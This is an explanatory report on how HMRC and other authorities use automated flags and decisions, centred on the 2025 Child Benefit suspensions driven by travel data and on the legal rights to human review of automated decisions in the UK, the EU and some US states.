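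A separate set of reviews covers automatic penalties, mostly for missing a deadline to file or pay. A computer can record that a return was late without any information about the reason, such as the taxpayer being in hospital. HMRC issued about 8.1 million automated penalties, penalty points and surcharges last year. It reviewed 74,738 and cancelled 64% of those. People who asked for a review probably had better excuses than those who didn't, so this doesn't mean that 64% of all such penalties are wrong.

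At the tribunal, 245 taxpayers won outright, about 8% of the cases it decided. HMRC can settle or drop its weak cases beforehand, so this figure doesn't measure an individual's chances. Reaching the tribunal may also take a long time. About 23,500 tax appeals were in progress, but 17,000 of them were on hold, generally until a related case was decided. That left about 6,500 active appeals, while tribunals and higher courts decided 2,989 during the year. Many appeals settle without a hearing, however.

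Complaints are for poor treatment, such as delay or rudeness. Someone who wants a different tax decision needs to request a review or an appeal, usually within 30 days. A taxpayer who complains first and waits for a reply, which takes 40 days on average, will already have missed that deadline.

People who are dissatisfied with HMRC's second response can go to the Adjudicator, and then to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman through their MP. The Adjudicator's Office (2025) expects HMRC to explain its decisions clearly and show that it understands the individual's circumstances, which is close to what the 2022 participants wanted. Success rates vary at this level. The ombudsman closed five detailed investigations into HMRC last year and partly upheld three. In 2024/25, 72 complaints about the Valuation Office Agency, now part of HMRC, went to the Adjudicator and six succeeded, according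 to HMRC's *Government response*. Compensation is usually small, averaging £125.27 that year (Sledge, 2026, *HMRC complaints hit five-year high as 93,589 grievances lodged*).

Taxpayers and their advisers rated HMRC's responsiveness 2.8 out of 10 in this year's survey on its charter, which sets out the service people can expect, according to Ross Martin's *HMRC scores poorly again in annual charter assessment*. They complained that HMRC was slow to reply but set them strict deadlines, and that they had no effective way to track or escalate a case. Only 719 people answered, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to take part.

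### What stops the bill

Talking to HMRC does not usually stop it from asking for money. During a check, people should keep filing returns and paying tax that is due. After a decision, someone who appeals against an income tax assessment can apply to postpone paying the disputed part, although interest builds up on whatever turns out to be due. They can also apply if they want a review, because an income tax review starts with an appeal to HMRC. For VAT, the tribunal normally won't hear an appeal until the business has paid the disputed tax, unless paying would cause hardship. People generally don't have to pay penalties for an inaccurate return until the appeal is over.

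Sending new information, asking for mediation or making a complaint doesn't suspend a bill by itself, so a taxpayer may still receive a demand after a sympathetic phone call. A formal appeal may delay payment, even if the taxpayer never speaks to anyone.

Postponement doesn't help someone whose money HMRC is holding. The Marriage Allowance claimant has no bill to postpone and has to wait for the check to end.

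### The distress an enquiry can cause

HMRC acknowledges that dealing with tax or debt can be stressful. It lists depression, stress and anxiety among the reasons someone may need extra support during a check, and its staff can refer people to the Samaritans. Its specialist teams gave extra support to around 210,000 people last year, and charities it funds helped about 44,000 more. These figures cover all of HMRC's work, so they don't show how many people became distressed because of an enquiry. Professional bodies that assess HMRC against its charter have urged it to recognise "the emotional side of dealing with HMRC".

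The best-known British case of distress over tax demands is the loan charge. It applied to people who had received part of their pay as loans, in schemes that HMRC regards as tax avoidance. Some faced very large bills, and many have spoken publicly about the strain. After an independent review in 2025, the government announced a final opportunity to settle, and HMRC wrote to tens of thousands of people about it. The dispute was about the schemes and the law taxing them, not AI. Better software would not have prevented this distress, and it would not remove all the distress that the 2022 participants feared from a fraud accusation.

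Delay makes an enquiry harder to bear, but HMRC has cut the number of cases more than three years old by 38% since April 2025. A smaller problem is that HMRC asks anyone who needs extra support during a check to tell the compliance officer. To get that support, someone with depression must disclose it to the official investigating them, or ask a friend or adviser to do so, when they have most reason to be guarded.

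## The HMRC child benefit suspensions of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, HMRC stopped paying Child Benefit to nearly 24,000 families because travel records suggested they had left the country. Most of them still lived in the UK. The fullest account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament.

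HMRC sent a list of child benefit claimants to the Home Office, which compared it with air passenger records and sent back the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for too long. Some catalogues list this as an AI incident, but it may not have involved AI in a strict sense, because software can match two lists without machine learning. HMRC also told the auditors that it used no automated decision-making, and that its staff opened the enquiries and stopped the payments. Although the case concerned a benefit rather than a tax, it is relevant to tax fraud detection because a flag that should only have been a reason to look more closely cost families money straight away.

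### The 2024 pilot

People normally have to live in the UK to claim Child Benefit. HMRC checks this when a parent first claims, but it may then have no contact with the family until the child turns 16. If the family moves abroad and doesn't tell HMRC, the payments can go on for years.

To find these families, HMRC used Advance Passenger Information, the details that airlines and other carriers must give the Home Office before a journey. It includes people who booked but didn't travel. Britain collects no border control data when people leave, so HMRC had no easy way to confirm that a passenger had gone. The Home Office warned HMRC that the travel data alone could not establish where someone lived.

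HMRC tried the method between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been away for 12 weeks or more. HMRC removed 79 after simple checks, such as whether the claimant had died. Experienced compliance staff then looked up the rest in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages, and removed another 527 who were evidently still working in Britain. The staff had to use some judgement, because a company director or someone with a workplace pension may appear in PAYE without living in the country.

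That left 3,656 claimants. HMRC stopped their payments as soon as it opened each enquiry, and asked them for evidence that they lived in the UK. It eventually found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries, and took this as support for stopping payments first. But the other 39%, or 1,411 claimants, were entitled to the money they lost for a time. So HMRC's design included suspending payments before asking for evidence from the beginning. This probably attracted little attention in 2024 because so few families were involved.

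HMRC also reduced human contact during the pilot. It at first invited claimants to a telephone interview, but few took part, and it dropped the interviews before the pilot ended.

### What HMRC changed before the rollout

HMRC had planned to staff the full exercise with officials from tax credits, a benefit that was closing, because they had experience of compliance work. When their transfer was delayed, HMRC used temporary staff instead. HMRC thought the PAYE check was too complicated for them, so in May 2025 a workshop of operational, analytical and policy staff decided to move the check from the start of the process to the end. This meant HMRC would look at families' employment records only after stopping their payments.

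According to a ministerial answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, HMRC "inadvertently omitted" the check. That is hard to reconcile with staff having decided at a workshop to omit it, although they may not have foreseen the consequences. HMRC's internal auditors later found that no single senior official was responsible for the exercise and that nobody had formally assessed the risks of changing it.

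HMRC also lengthened the form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (EEA), which covers the EU and three neighbouring countries, to find out whether they had rights under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. In a third, accidental change, the Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of 12 months, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

The table sets out how the process changed, including the relaunch in 2026.

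| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 | Second rollout, from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment check | Before contacting the family | After stopping payments | Before contacting the family |
| Child Benefit payments | Stopped when the enquiry opened | Stopped when the enquiry opened | Stopped only if the claimant didn't reply within a month |
| Types of journey in the data | Flights | Flights | Flights, ferries and the Channel Tunnel |
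| First form | 5 pages, 14 questions | 14 pages and 73 questions for EEA journeys, otherwise 7 pages and 18 questions | 6 pages, 15 questions |

The rollout began in August 2025 with a few hundred enquiries a week, and HMRC sharply increased the pace from mid-September. The Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, told MPs that HMRC became aware in mid-October of the effect of removing the check. Yet HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week. By the time it stopped at the end of the month, it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. It deferred the cases of more than 14,000 others whom the Home Office had flagged.

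If staff made every suspension, as HMRC says, there was a human in the loop nearly 24,000 times, but their involvement was hardly meaningful. Staff had the authority to stop a payment, but apart from a few simple checks, such as whether the claimant worked abroad for the government, they had little except the travel record to help them decide whether they should. HMRC itself doubted that they had the experience to judge a PAYE record.

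### How much the missing check explains

In late October, HMRC brought back a simplified PAYE check that gave claimants the benefit of the doubt. It trained the temporary staff to carry out the check, although in May it had considered this task too difficult for them. By the middle of November, HMRC had used the check to restore payments to 5,327 families.

However, the check cleared fewer than four in ten of the families who proved to be eligible. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC confirmed another 8,829 as eligible in other ways. If HMRC had applied the simplified check at the start, it would still have suspended 18,467 claimants, about 48% of them eligible. PAYE doesn't cover parents who are self-employed or out of work. Suspending payments before asking families therefore mattered at least as much as omitting the check. Asking first would have spared eligible families the loss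 of income whether or not they appeared in PAYE, as long as they replied.

### Missing returns and flights nobody took

Many of the false positives came from gaps in the travel data that HMRC already knew about. Someone who flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel seemed never to have returned, because the matching covered only flights. People who cancelled a trip at the last minute could appear to have emigrated. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one such family, whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. Some claims were for children born after the supposed absence, which the PAYE check might have exposed.

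Northern Ireland residents often fly home through Dublin and cross the land border, so the Home Office has no record of their return. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants there and found 744 (90%) eligible.

Simon Pilbrow, from Staines-upon-Thames, took his wife and two children to Vienna for five days in 2023. He told The Detail, in *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*, that they had flown both ways through Heathrow, but HMRC wrote in October 2025 that it had no record of his return. The pilot's 12-month search would not have covered this holiday. Pilbrow worked at Tesco and pointed out that HMRC could see this from his PAYE record.

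### What families met when they phoned

James Willis, an electrical engineer from Devon, lost the Child Benefit for his two-year-old son after a short trip to Ireland for his sister's funeral. When he rang HMRC, the person who answered said it could take up to ten weeks to restore the payments once HMRC had his documents. "I expected a human reply," he told The Detail, meaning one from someone who would recognise an obvious mistake and see from HMRC's other records that he was working.

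Willis had reached HMRC, but he didn't get the kind of answer he expected from a human. He wanted someone to understand his situation and correct the error, two wishes that also appear in surveys. HMRC might have corrected much of the error by quickly checking his PAYE record, but that would not have made up for his having to search for the boarding passes from his trip to his sister's funeral, which he found insensitive.

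During the first rollout, HMRC asked for four kinds of evidence:

- three months of bank statements
- tickets or booking confirmations showing when the person left and came back
- a letter from the child's nursery, school or college
- a recent medical document, such as a patient summary from a GP

The last item was harder to produce for parents of healthy children. Willis's son had not needed a doctor since January, and his father felt bad about using a GP's time for a pointless letter. The longer form also contained 27 questions about the claimant's partner. HMRC had expected eligible families to face only a "small additional administrational burden", and had not asked its own customer service specialists to help design the letters.

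Telephone calls rose from 132 in the week beginning 15 September to 3,205 in the week beginning 27 October. HMRC then set up a dedicated team to answer them. Claimants could now confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents, which let the staff answering calls settle cases. Those who still had to send evidence got four more weeks. By mid-November, HMRC had finished 76% of its enquiries into families who proved to be eligible, though the automatic PAYE check accounts for about half of those.

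HMRC apologised to the families and backdated the payments it restored. Its chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs in November that the department had "streamlined" the process. Dame Meg Hillier, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, called the rollout "cavalier", according to *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* (Dunton, 2025).

### What HMRC could not measure

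HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long eligible families had waited, on average, for their payments to resume. It believed that most of them had received the 73-question form, but it couldn't easily extract the number from its data. It had no targets for how claimants experienced the process. It counted the calls it handled, more than 22,500 between August 2025 and February 2026, but didn't track other measures of the support callers received.

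These gaps make the harm difficult to judge. At 2026/27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so a ten-week interruption would withhold about £450. A comfortable household might barely notice, but a parent on a low income could fall behind with the rent. HMRC could not say how many families were in either position. The distress is known mainly from press interviews, which show that some people suffered but not how many.

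### Why one figure is 59% and another is over 70%

By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed 59% of the suspended claims as eligible and 38% as ineligible, according to the National Audit Office. The rest were unresolved, mostly because claimants had asked HMRC to reconsider. But the Public Accounts Committee's page announcing its inquiry, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), says HMRC had reported restoring payments in over 70% of the initial cases by January.

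The higher figure comes from Marks, who told the Treasury Committee in January that 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants, almost 72%, were legitimate (Sledge, *HMRC slammed for 'egregious error' as 71% wrongly accused*, 2026). HMRC withdrew the figure two months later. According to the summary of Marks's letter in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), HMRC's analysts had found recording errors, and the earlier counts wrongly included cases that staff had assessed but never opened.

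HMRC's latest letter to the Treasury Committee, Marks (2026), includes corrected figures for each month. At the end of December 2025, HMRC had confirmed about 12,800 claimants as eligible, or 54% of the total. It had found 1,000 ineligible, and 10,000 enquiries were still open. The "over 70%" figure was therefore already too high when Marks gave it. The 59% figure is better because it comes from corrected data and HMRC had finished nearly all the enquiries by then.

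The count of ineligible claimants, which rose from 1,000 to 9,600 in January and February, is not exact either. HMRC ends the payments of people who don't respond, and Marks had told MPs in January that those whose cases were still open had not answered letters, phone calls or other contacts. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. A failure to respond is reasonable evidence that someone has moved abroad, but a family might also not respond because it had moved within Britain or was afraid to open another letter from HMRC. According to The Detail, claimants in the pilot later overturned around 14% of the findings against them.

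Some ineligible people living abroad probably kept the benefit, which became easier once claimants could confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. HMRC believes this change explains why it found a smaller share of people ineligible than in the pilot.

### HMRC's case for the exercise

HMRC spent £13.3 billion on Child Benefit in 2024/25, and estimates that it lost £270 million, or 2%, to fraud and error. Unreported moves abroad are among the most common causes. The National Audit Office agrees that HMRC was right to look for them, and says this experience shouldn't deter HMRC from using new methods. HMRC had considered asking all 6.9 million families to prove their eligibility periodically instead, which would have troubled far more people who had done nothing wrong.

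HMRC estimated that the pilot prevented about £15 million in incorrect payments. Marks had put the figure at £17 million in a November 2025 letter, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). HMRC used the results to forecast £366 million in savings over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 it spent. The government usually expects a return of at least £3 for every £1 spent on this kind of work.

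The first rollout saved an estimated £60 million, less than half of the £128 million HMRC had expected in the first year. That is roughly £6,300 for each of the 9,500 or so ineligible claims. A family with two children receives about £2,300 a year, so the estimate probably includes payments HMRC would otherwise have made in later years. Even a much lower estimate would leave a real saving. But HMRC found people ineligible for many reasons, including forgetting to report a move, so it would be wrong to call all 9,300 claimants now in that group fraudsters.

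HMRC also points out that complaints remained low and that by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. These figures are weak evidence that families were content. The complaint figures cover all of HMRC's Child Benefit enquiries, and claimants had to show financial loss or distress to receive compensation. Many who had just spent weeks proving where they lived may not have wanted to start another process. HMRC handled almost as many calls as it had opened enquiries, which suggests the disruption affected more families than complained.

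### The relaunch

HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026. Claimants now have at least a month to reply before HMRC stops any payments, and those who miss that deadline have another month before it makes a final decision. HMRC asks for travel documents and bank statements as evidence, and has accepted them online since April. A journey through the Republic of Ireland no longer triggers an investigation of a Northern Ireland resident.

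For the first few months, HMRC ran the exercise under closer supervision, which it called "hypercare". It opened only 50 new enquiries a week, later 100, and a separate team checked the handling of every case. Staff also rang claimants to offer help and find out whether they understood the letters. HMRC had dropped telephone interviews in the pilot because few people attended, but these calls didn't require an appointment.

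By 27 July, according to Marks, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries in the relaunch and closed about 650. In just under half of the closed cases, the family was ineligible. That share may rise, because in the first rollout HMRC cleared eligible families quickly and took longer to decide against the others. Even with better checks, the flags remain unreliable. Many eligible families receive a letter, but they should keep their benefit if they answer it in time.

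For the first rollout, HMRC had by then confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, with around 100 enquiries still open. In the same letter, dated 2 September 2026, Marks says the closer supervision has ended and the exercise is now part of HMRC's ordinary work. He expects it to save less than the £350 million the government announced in 2024. To limit the shortfall, HMRC is considering searching further back in time, with safeguards against investigating absences from before the claim began, a problem raised by the accidental five-year search in 2025.

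In late June 2026, the Public Accounts Committee was still collecting written evidence, with a deadline of 3 July, and its inquiry page listed no hearing or report. The September letter responds to the auditors' findings and doesn't mention a committee report.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar harm on a much larger scale. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their annual income in tax records, often spreading the annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights. Someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have hidden earnings while on benefits. The government demanded money back unless the person could prove otherwise.

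The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the first letters directed people to a website and left out the dedicated helpline's number. Many people who had trouble with the website struggled to find anyone who could explain the debt or correct it. The commission also heard that the demands had made people feel like criminals. Two mothers gave evidence about sons who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts.

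Robodebt's averaging had no proper basis in law, whereas HMRC obtained the travel data under an Act of Parliament. HMRC also changed its process within weeks of noticing the problem, while the Australian government continued averaging for almost three years after the first public outcry. But in both countries, officials treated a mismatch between records as enough to act on, and left people to find the documents that would prove them innocent.

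## What the law gives people: rights to human review

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had used no automated decision-making to suspend Child Benefit. This matters legally because UK data protection law gives people a right to human review only if software made the decision without meaningful human involvement. If an official was meaningfully involved, people don't have that right, even if the decision was poor. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, explains that human review therefore helps to determine whether a decision was "solely automated", and is also one of the safeguards an organisation must offer if it was.

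On 5 February 2026, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Section 80* (2025) replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the data protection law that Britain inherited from the EU. The old article allowed important decisions by software alone only if a contract required them, a law authorised them or the person had explicitly consented. The new Articles 22A to 22D generally allow them if the organisation provides safeguards. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

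The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026 and plans to use it as a basis for a statutory code of practice (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later that year (*AI and recruitment*). The draft shows how the regulator interprets the law, but a court could interpret it differently.

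### The test, step by step

First, there has to be a decision about someone. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) defines a decision as a conclusion, reached after some analysis of personal information, that may influence what happens or affect the person's rights. Software that only applies a rule that a human has set may not be making a decision. The ICO's example is a business that decides in advance which payment cards it will take and has a machine accept or reject cards on that basis.

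The decision must also have a legal effect or a similarly significant one. Refusing a benefit, determining how much tax someone owes and issuing a penalty all have legal effects. Freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can be similarly significant because of its effect on the customer's finances. For less obvious cases, the ICO lists areas of life to consider, such as money, work, housing, reputation and access to health care. Distress, which explained much of the demand for a human in the 2022 study's tax case, is not on the list. But the ICO accepts that a decision with little effect on most people may be significant for someone already at risk.

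The last condition is that the decision was solely automated, which Article 22A defines as having no meaningful human involvement. The ICO expects someone to review each decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limitations and have the authority to change the result. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unreviewed. Designing the software or entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement either. Organisations must also consider how far they relied on profiling, which is the use of software to evaluate or predict something about a person, since a reviewer may find a profile hard to question.

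According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, many employers described their recruitment tools as supporting human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

If a decision meets all three conditions, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell the person about it and let them make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says the information must explain the particular decision, including which factors contributed and whether another organisation's data influenced it. The reviewer must consider any new evidence as well as the data the software used. The organisation has a month to act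 on the request, and can take two more months if the case is complex.

None of this guarantees a conversation. An organisation could take representations through an online form and send the reviewer's conclusion by letter.

The ICO can investigate, order changes and impose fines, and individuals can go to court. Since 19 June 2026, organisations have also had a duty to handle data protection complaints themselves. It is less certain whether a regulator can judge a complicated government system. Ravi Naik, a data rights lawyer, asked in evidence recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) whether a regulator looking at welfare software would be able to scrutinise it properly or would simply defer to it.

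### Fraud flags and stopped payments

The bookkeeper whose inheritance led to a flag probably has no right to human review under these rules. The flag doesn't change her tax bill, and an official decides whether to open a check. If that official glances at a risk score and approves every case, the official's involvement is probably not meaningful under the ICO's criteria. But she would still have to show that the check significantly affected her, which might be easier if HMRC were also holding back a refund. She would also need to know how carefully the official had looked, and HMRC is unlikely to tell her.

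The Child Benefit suspensions of 2025 make a stronger case. Stopping a benefit clearly affects someone's legal rights. The software also inferred from travel records that particular people had been abroad, and the UK GDPR's definition of profiling expressly includes analysing someone's location or movements. This would weaken any argument from HMRC that the software only applied a fixed rule about the length of an absence.

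The main dispute would be about the staff who opened the enquiries, usually with only the travel record to go on. Under the ICO's current criteria, their involvement looks much like the "token gesture" its guidance warns against. A court might still find that their authority and the few checks they made were enough.

The old rules would apply to that argument, because *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6 and Transitional* (2026) applies the new ones only to decisions taken on or after 5 February 2026. Under the Data Protection Act 2018 as it stood in 2025, an organisation that relied on legal authority to make a solely automated decision had to tell the person in writing. The person then had a month to ask for reconsideration or a fresh decision, and the organisation normally had a month to respond. HMRC regarded the suspensions as human decisions, so it had no reason to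 send that notice. A one-month deadline would have helped James Willis, whom HMRC told to expect a wait of up to ten weeks.

It is unclear whether HMRC's automatic late-filing penalties fall under the new rules. The ICO lists penalties among decisions with a legal effect. But Parliament set the amounts and when HMRC charges them, so the software may only be applying a rule. If so, someone who was in hospital on the filing date has no data protection right to a human review and has to rely on HMRC's reviews and appeals.

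### What HMRC may do by computer

Tax law separately allows HMRC to use computers for work that legislation gives to its officers. *Finance Act 2020, Section 103* (2020) covers anything an officer can do under a law relating to taxation, including sending notices, correcting returns, assessing tax and determining penalties. The section also applies to work done before it became law, unless a court or tribunal ruled before 11 March 2020 that the work was invalid because no officer had done it.

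The Treasury minister Jesse Norman told MPs that the measure put existing practice "beyond doubt" and created no new obligations for taxpayers, according to TheyWorkForYou's *HMRC* (2020). Manning, Lloyd and Jackson (2020), in *Section 103*, thought it might allow much more. The listed functions are only examples, and the lawyers were concerned that HMRC might automate discovery assessments, which are bills for tax it believes it missed, and penalties that involve discretion. A computer can easily tell that a return is late, but deciding whether a taxpayer was careless or dishonest takes more judgement and would matter much more to the bookkeeper.

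Peter Marano challenged HMRC over a tax return for 2012/13 that he had not filed on time. HMRC had assessed him for about £5.7 million in tax and added a late-filing penalty of £574,422. He argued that HMRC had to prove an officer was involved in issuing the notice that required the return. The Upper Tribunal found HMRC's evidence of this insufficient, but held that section 103 had removed the need for it, so HMRC only had to prove that the notice was its own. The Court of Appeal's *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024) describes this reasoning and notes that the appeal did not concern whether section 103 would allow a fully automated process.

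Section 103 makes an act by computer as valid as an officer's, but it contains nothing about data protection. A computer could therefore issue a valid tax assessment while the taxpayer kept the right to have a human review it. The section also covers only taxation, so it probably doesn't apply to Child Benefit.

### When someone is under suspicion

The Data Protection Act 2018 allows HMRC to withhold information from people it suspects if disclosure would be likely to prejudice the detection of crime or the collection of tax. A related exemption covers the risk categories that government systems give people for tax purposes, if revealing them would stop a system from working effectively. The ICO has interpreted the first exemption as not removing people's rights over automated decisions. But a taxpayer who cannot find out about a risk category will struggle to show that it led to an automated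 decision.

A different part of the Act covers criminal investigations. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended in 2025, uses almost the same test but counts only adverse effects. An investigating authority can withhold the usual safeguards if it needs to avoid obstructing an inquiry or prejudicing the detection of crime. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A suspect may therefore get a human review without requesting it, but not know about it or have a chance to explain where the money came from.

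### Why the right rarely reaches a chatbot

A supportive conversation with a chatbot usually involves no decision in the legal sense. A bad reply can do serious harm, but it doesn't normally grant, refuse or withdraw anything that the person could ask someone to reconsider. OpenAI's alerts to trusted contacts are closer to a decision, but OpenAI's staff review each case before an alert is sent. The right to human review therefore barely covers the situation in which the 2022 participants most wanted a human.

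Triage tools may be different. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital whose software sorts incoming patients by predicted risk. The hospital is making automated decisions if it triages patients on that basis without meaningful human involvement. An NHS Talking Therapies service would probably be doing the same if it let a chatbot's risk tag determine who waited longest, but it would not be if a clinician read every referral and set the priorities.

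Limbic Access also directs some people to other services, which might amount to refusing them access, depending partly on what they can still do afterwards. Sending someone away because their GP is outside the area looks like applying a fixed rule, but sending them away because they are in crisis is more likely to be a decision, and one that uses health data. Article 22B would allow such a decision without meaningful human involvement only with the person's explicit consent or, in some circumstances, for reasons of substantial public interest.

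The right lets people challenge a result afterwards. Even if it applied here, a one-month deadline would be too long for a person in crisis, who needs someone to answer during the conversation.

### The European rules

The original Article 22 still applies in the EU. It gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable protections.

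The EU's Court of Justice broadened the article in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA said it had made no decision because it had calculated the person's credit score, but a bank had refused the loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a fraud score might count as a decision if officials nearly always followed it. British courts don't have to follow the ruling, but they may take it into account.

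A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In 2025 the court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the personal data was actually used, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

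The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can recognise the danger of accepting their output too readily, and can override them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that the Act also requires a "stop" button or similar, but rarely gives enough detail to settle who may use it and when. People can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, but the Act doesn't give them a right to speak to whoever oversees the system.

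The high-risk list includes AI that determines eligibility for public benefits or triages emergency patients. The Act's preamble says that systems intended for tax authorities to use in administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems, so someone facing a civil tax enquiry may get little protection from these duties. The EU has postponed the duties for listed uses, such as benefits decisions, until 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation depends on the same classification, so it probably won't have much effect before then either.

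### Laws about reaching a person

A few laws deal more directly with the problem of getting hold of someone.

| Law | What it requires | Who enforces it | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's customer service law | Large companies and essential services must let customers speak to a person on request | Consumer authorities, through fines | Passed in December 2025, with a year for companies to adapt |
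| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Human review on request of certain important decisions, "to the extent commercially reasonable" | The state's attorney general | Begins in January 2027 |
| New York's law on AI companions | A protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services | The state's attorney general | In force |
| California's SB 243 | A published protocol for talk of suicide or self-harm, including referral to crisis services | Injured users, through the courts | In force, with annual reports from July 2027 |
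| California's PAUSE bill | Silence from the chatbot after repeated signs of crisis, until a human reviews the exchange | Injured users, through the courts | Not enacted |

Spain's law comes closest to what most people mean when they ask for a human, and it sets a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes. But it is a consumer law, so it would not help someone trying to reach a tax inspector, and it can't ensure that the person who answers has the authority to solve the problem.

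Colorado's law covers decisions, so a supportive chat would probably fall outside it, as in the UK. How often people get a review will depend largely on what "commercially reasonable" means. A company with millions of customers and few staff might say it can't afford many reviews, although its customers may need them most. Nobody has yet had a chance to enforce the right.

The New York and California laws cover companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. California's definition can include general-purpose chatbots, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), but it excludes customer service bots. Under California's SB 243, someone harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A company can comply by showing a helpline number,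 and neither law requires it to have a person available.

In 2025, Illinois prohibited companies from providing therapy through AI without a licensed professional, and the state can fine violators. The law requires a human to be involved in anything offered as therapy, but it may not help someone who confides in an ordinary chatbot, because that isn't therapy in this sense.

California's PAUSE bill would have gone further than the other chatbot laws. It covered any "credible crisis expression", meaning a statement that reasonably indicated, in context, that someone intended or wanted to harm themselves or others. After a user's first such statement, the chatbot would have had to acknowledge their distress, encourage them to seek human support and show them the 988 crisis line. After a second within 72 hours, it would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had read the exchange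 in context and decided what to do. The moderator could have ended the pause, suspended the account, or notified suitable contacts or the authorities.

A mental health organisation sponsored the bill, and its author argued that people in crisis need to take a break from the chatbot and be directed to trained professionals. By 21 May 2026 the bill had passed from the Assembly to the Senate, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026). The committee's account mentions no deadline for the moderator's review and no requirement that the moderator talk to the user. The pause might have helped people whose conversations with a chatbot were making them worse. But someone who had turned to a chatbot because nobody else was available could have lost their only conversation and been left with a helpline number for an unknown time.

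### Should there be a general right to a human decision?

These laws give rights in particular circumstances. Legal scholars disagree about whether people should have a general right to have humans make important decisions about them.

One argument for human review is that a judge should be someone who could be judged in return. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that democratic equality depends on this. A juror could one day be a defendant, and a tax officer also pays tax, but software never faces decisions like the ones it makes. If this is right, even a perfectly accurate machine would lack something a decision-maker should have. The argument is most persuasive for criminal trials and less so for a £100 penalty for a late tax return.

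Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that accuracy alone won't persuade people that an authority is using its power rightfully. He says they also need reasons they can understand and a "credible second look", which includes an accessible way to challenge a decision, an impartial review and an effective remedy. He would accept short letters in plain language as explanations, and he wants authorities to publish timetables for reviews. His argument supports a right to a proper review more than a right to have a human make the original decision.

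Aziz Huq opposes a general right to have a human decide in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He concludes that neither people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, nor the need for individual treatment, nor harm to others, nor the rule of law justifies such a right, partly because human decisions can also be opaque, biased and careless. He argues that people would do better with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one from a system that authorities have designed and tested to respect due process, privacy and equality.

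Huq's proposal would have helped many families in the Child Benefit case, because proper testing against employment records could have shown HMRC that it was about to flag many of them wrongly. But no test devised in advance could have accounted for some families' circumstances, and those families would still have needed someone to consider their explanation.

A human decision in every case is harder to justify on cost than a review on request. HMRC reviews fewer than 1% of its automatic penalties, so if officers had to decide them all, they would consider more than 100 times as many cases. Most would involve people who had simply filed or paid late. But a right to review on request doesn't help people who are too ill, frightened or busy to ask, and they may have good excuses too.

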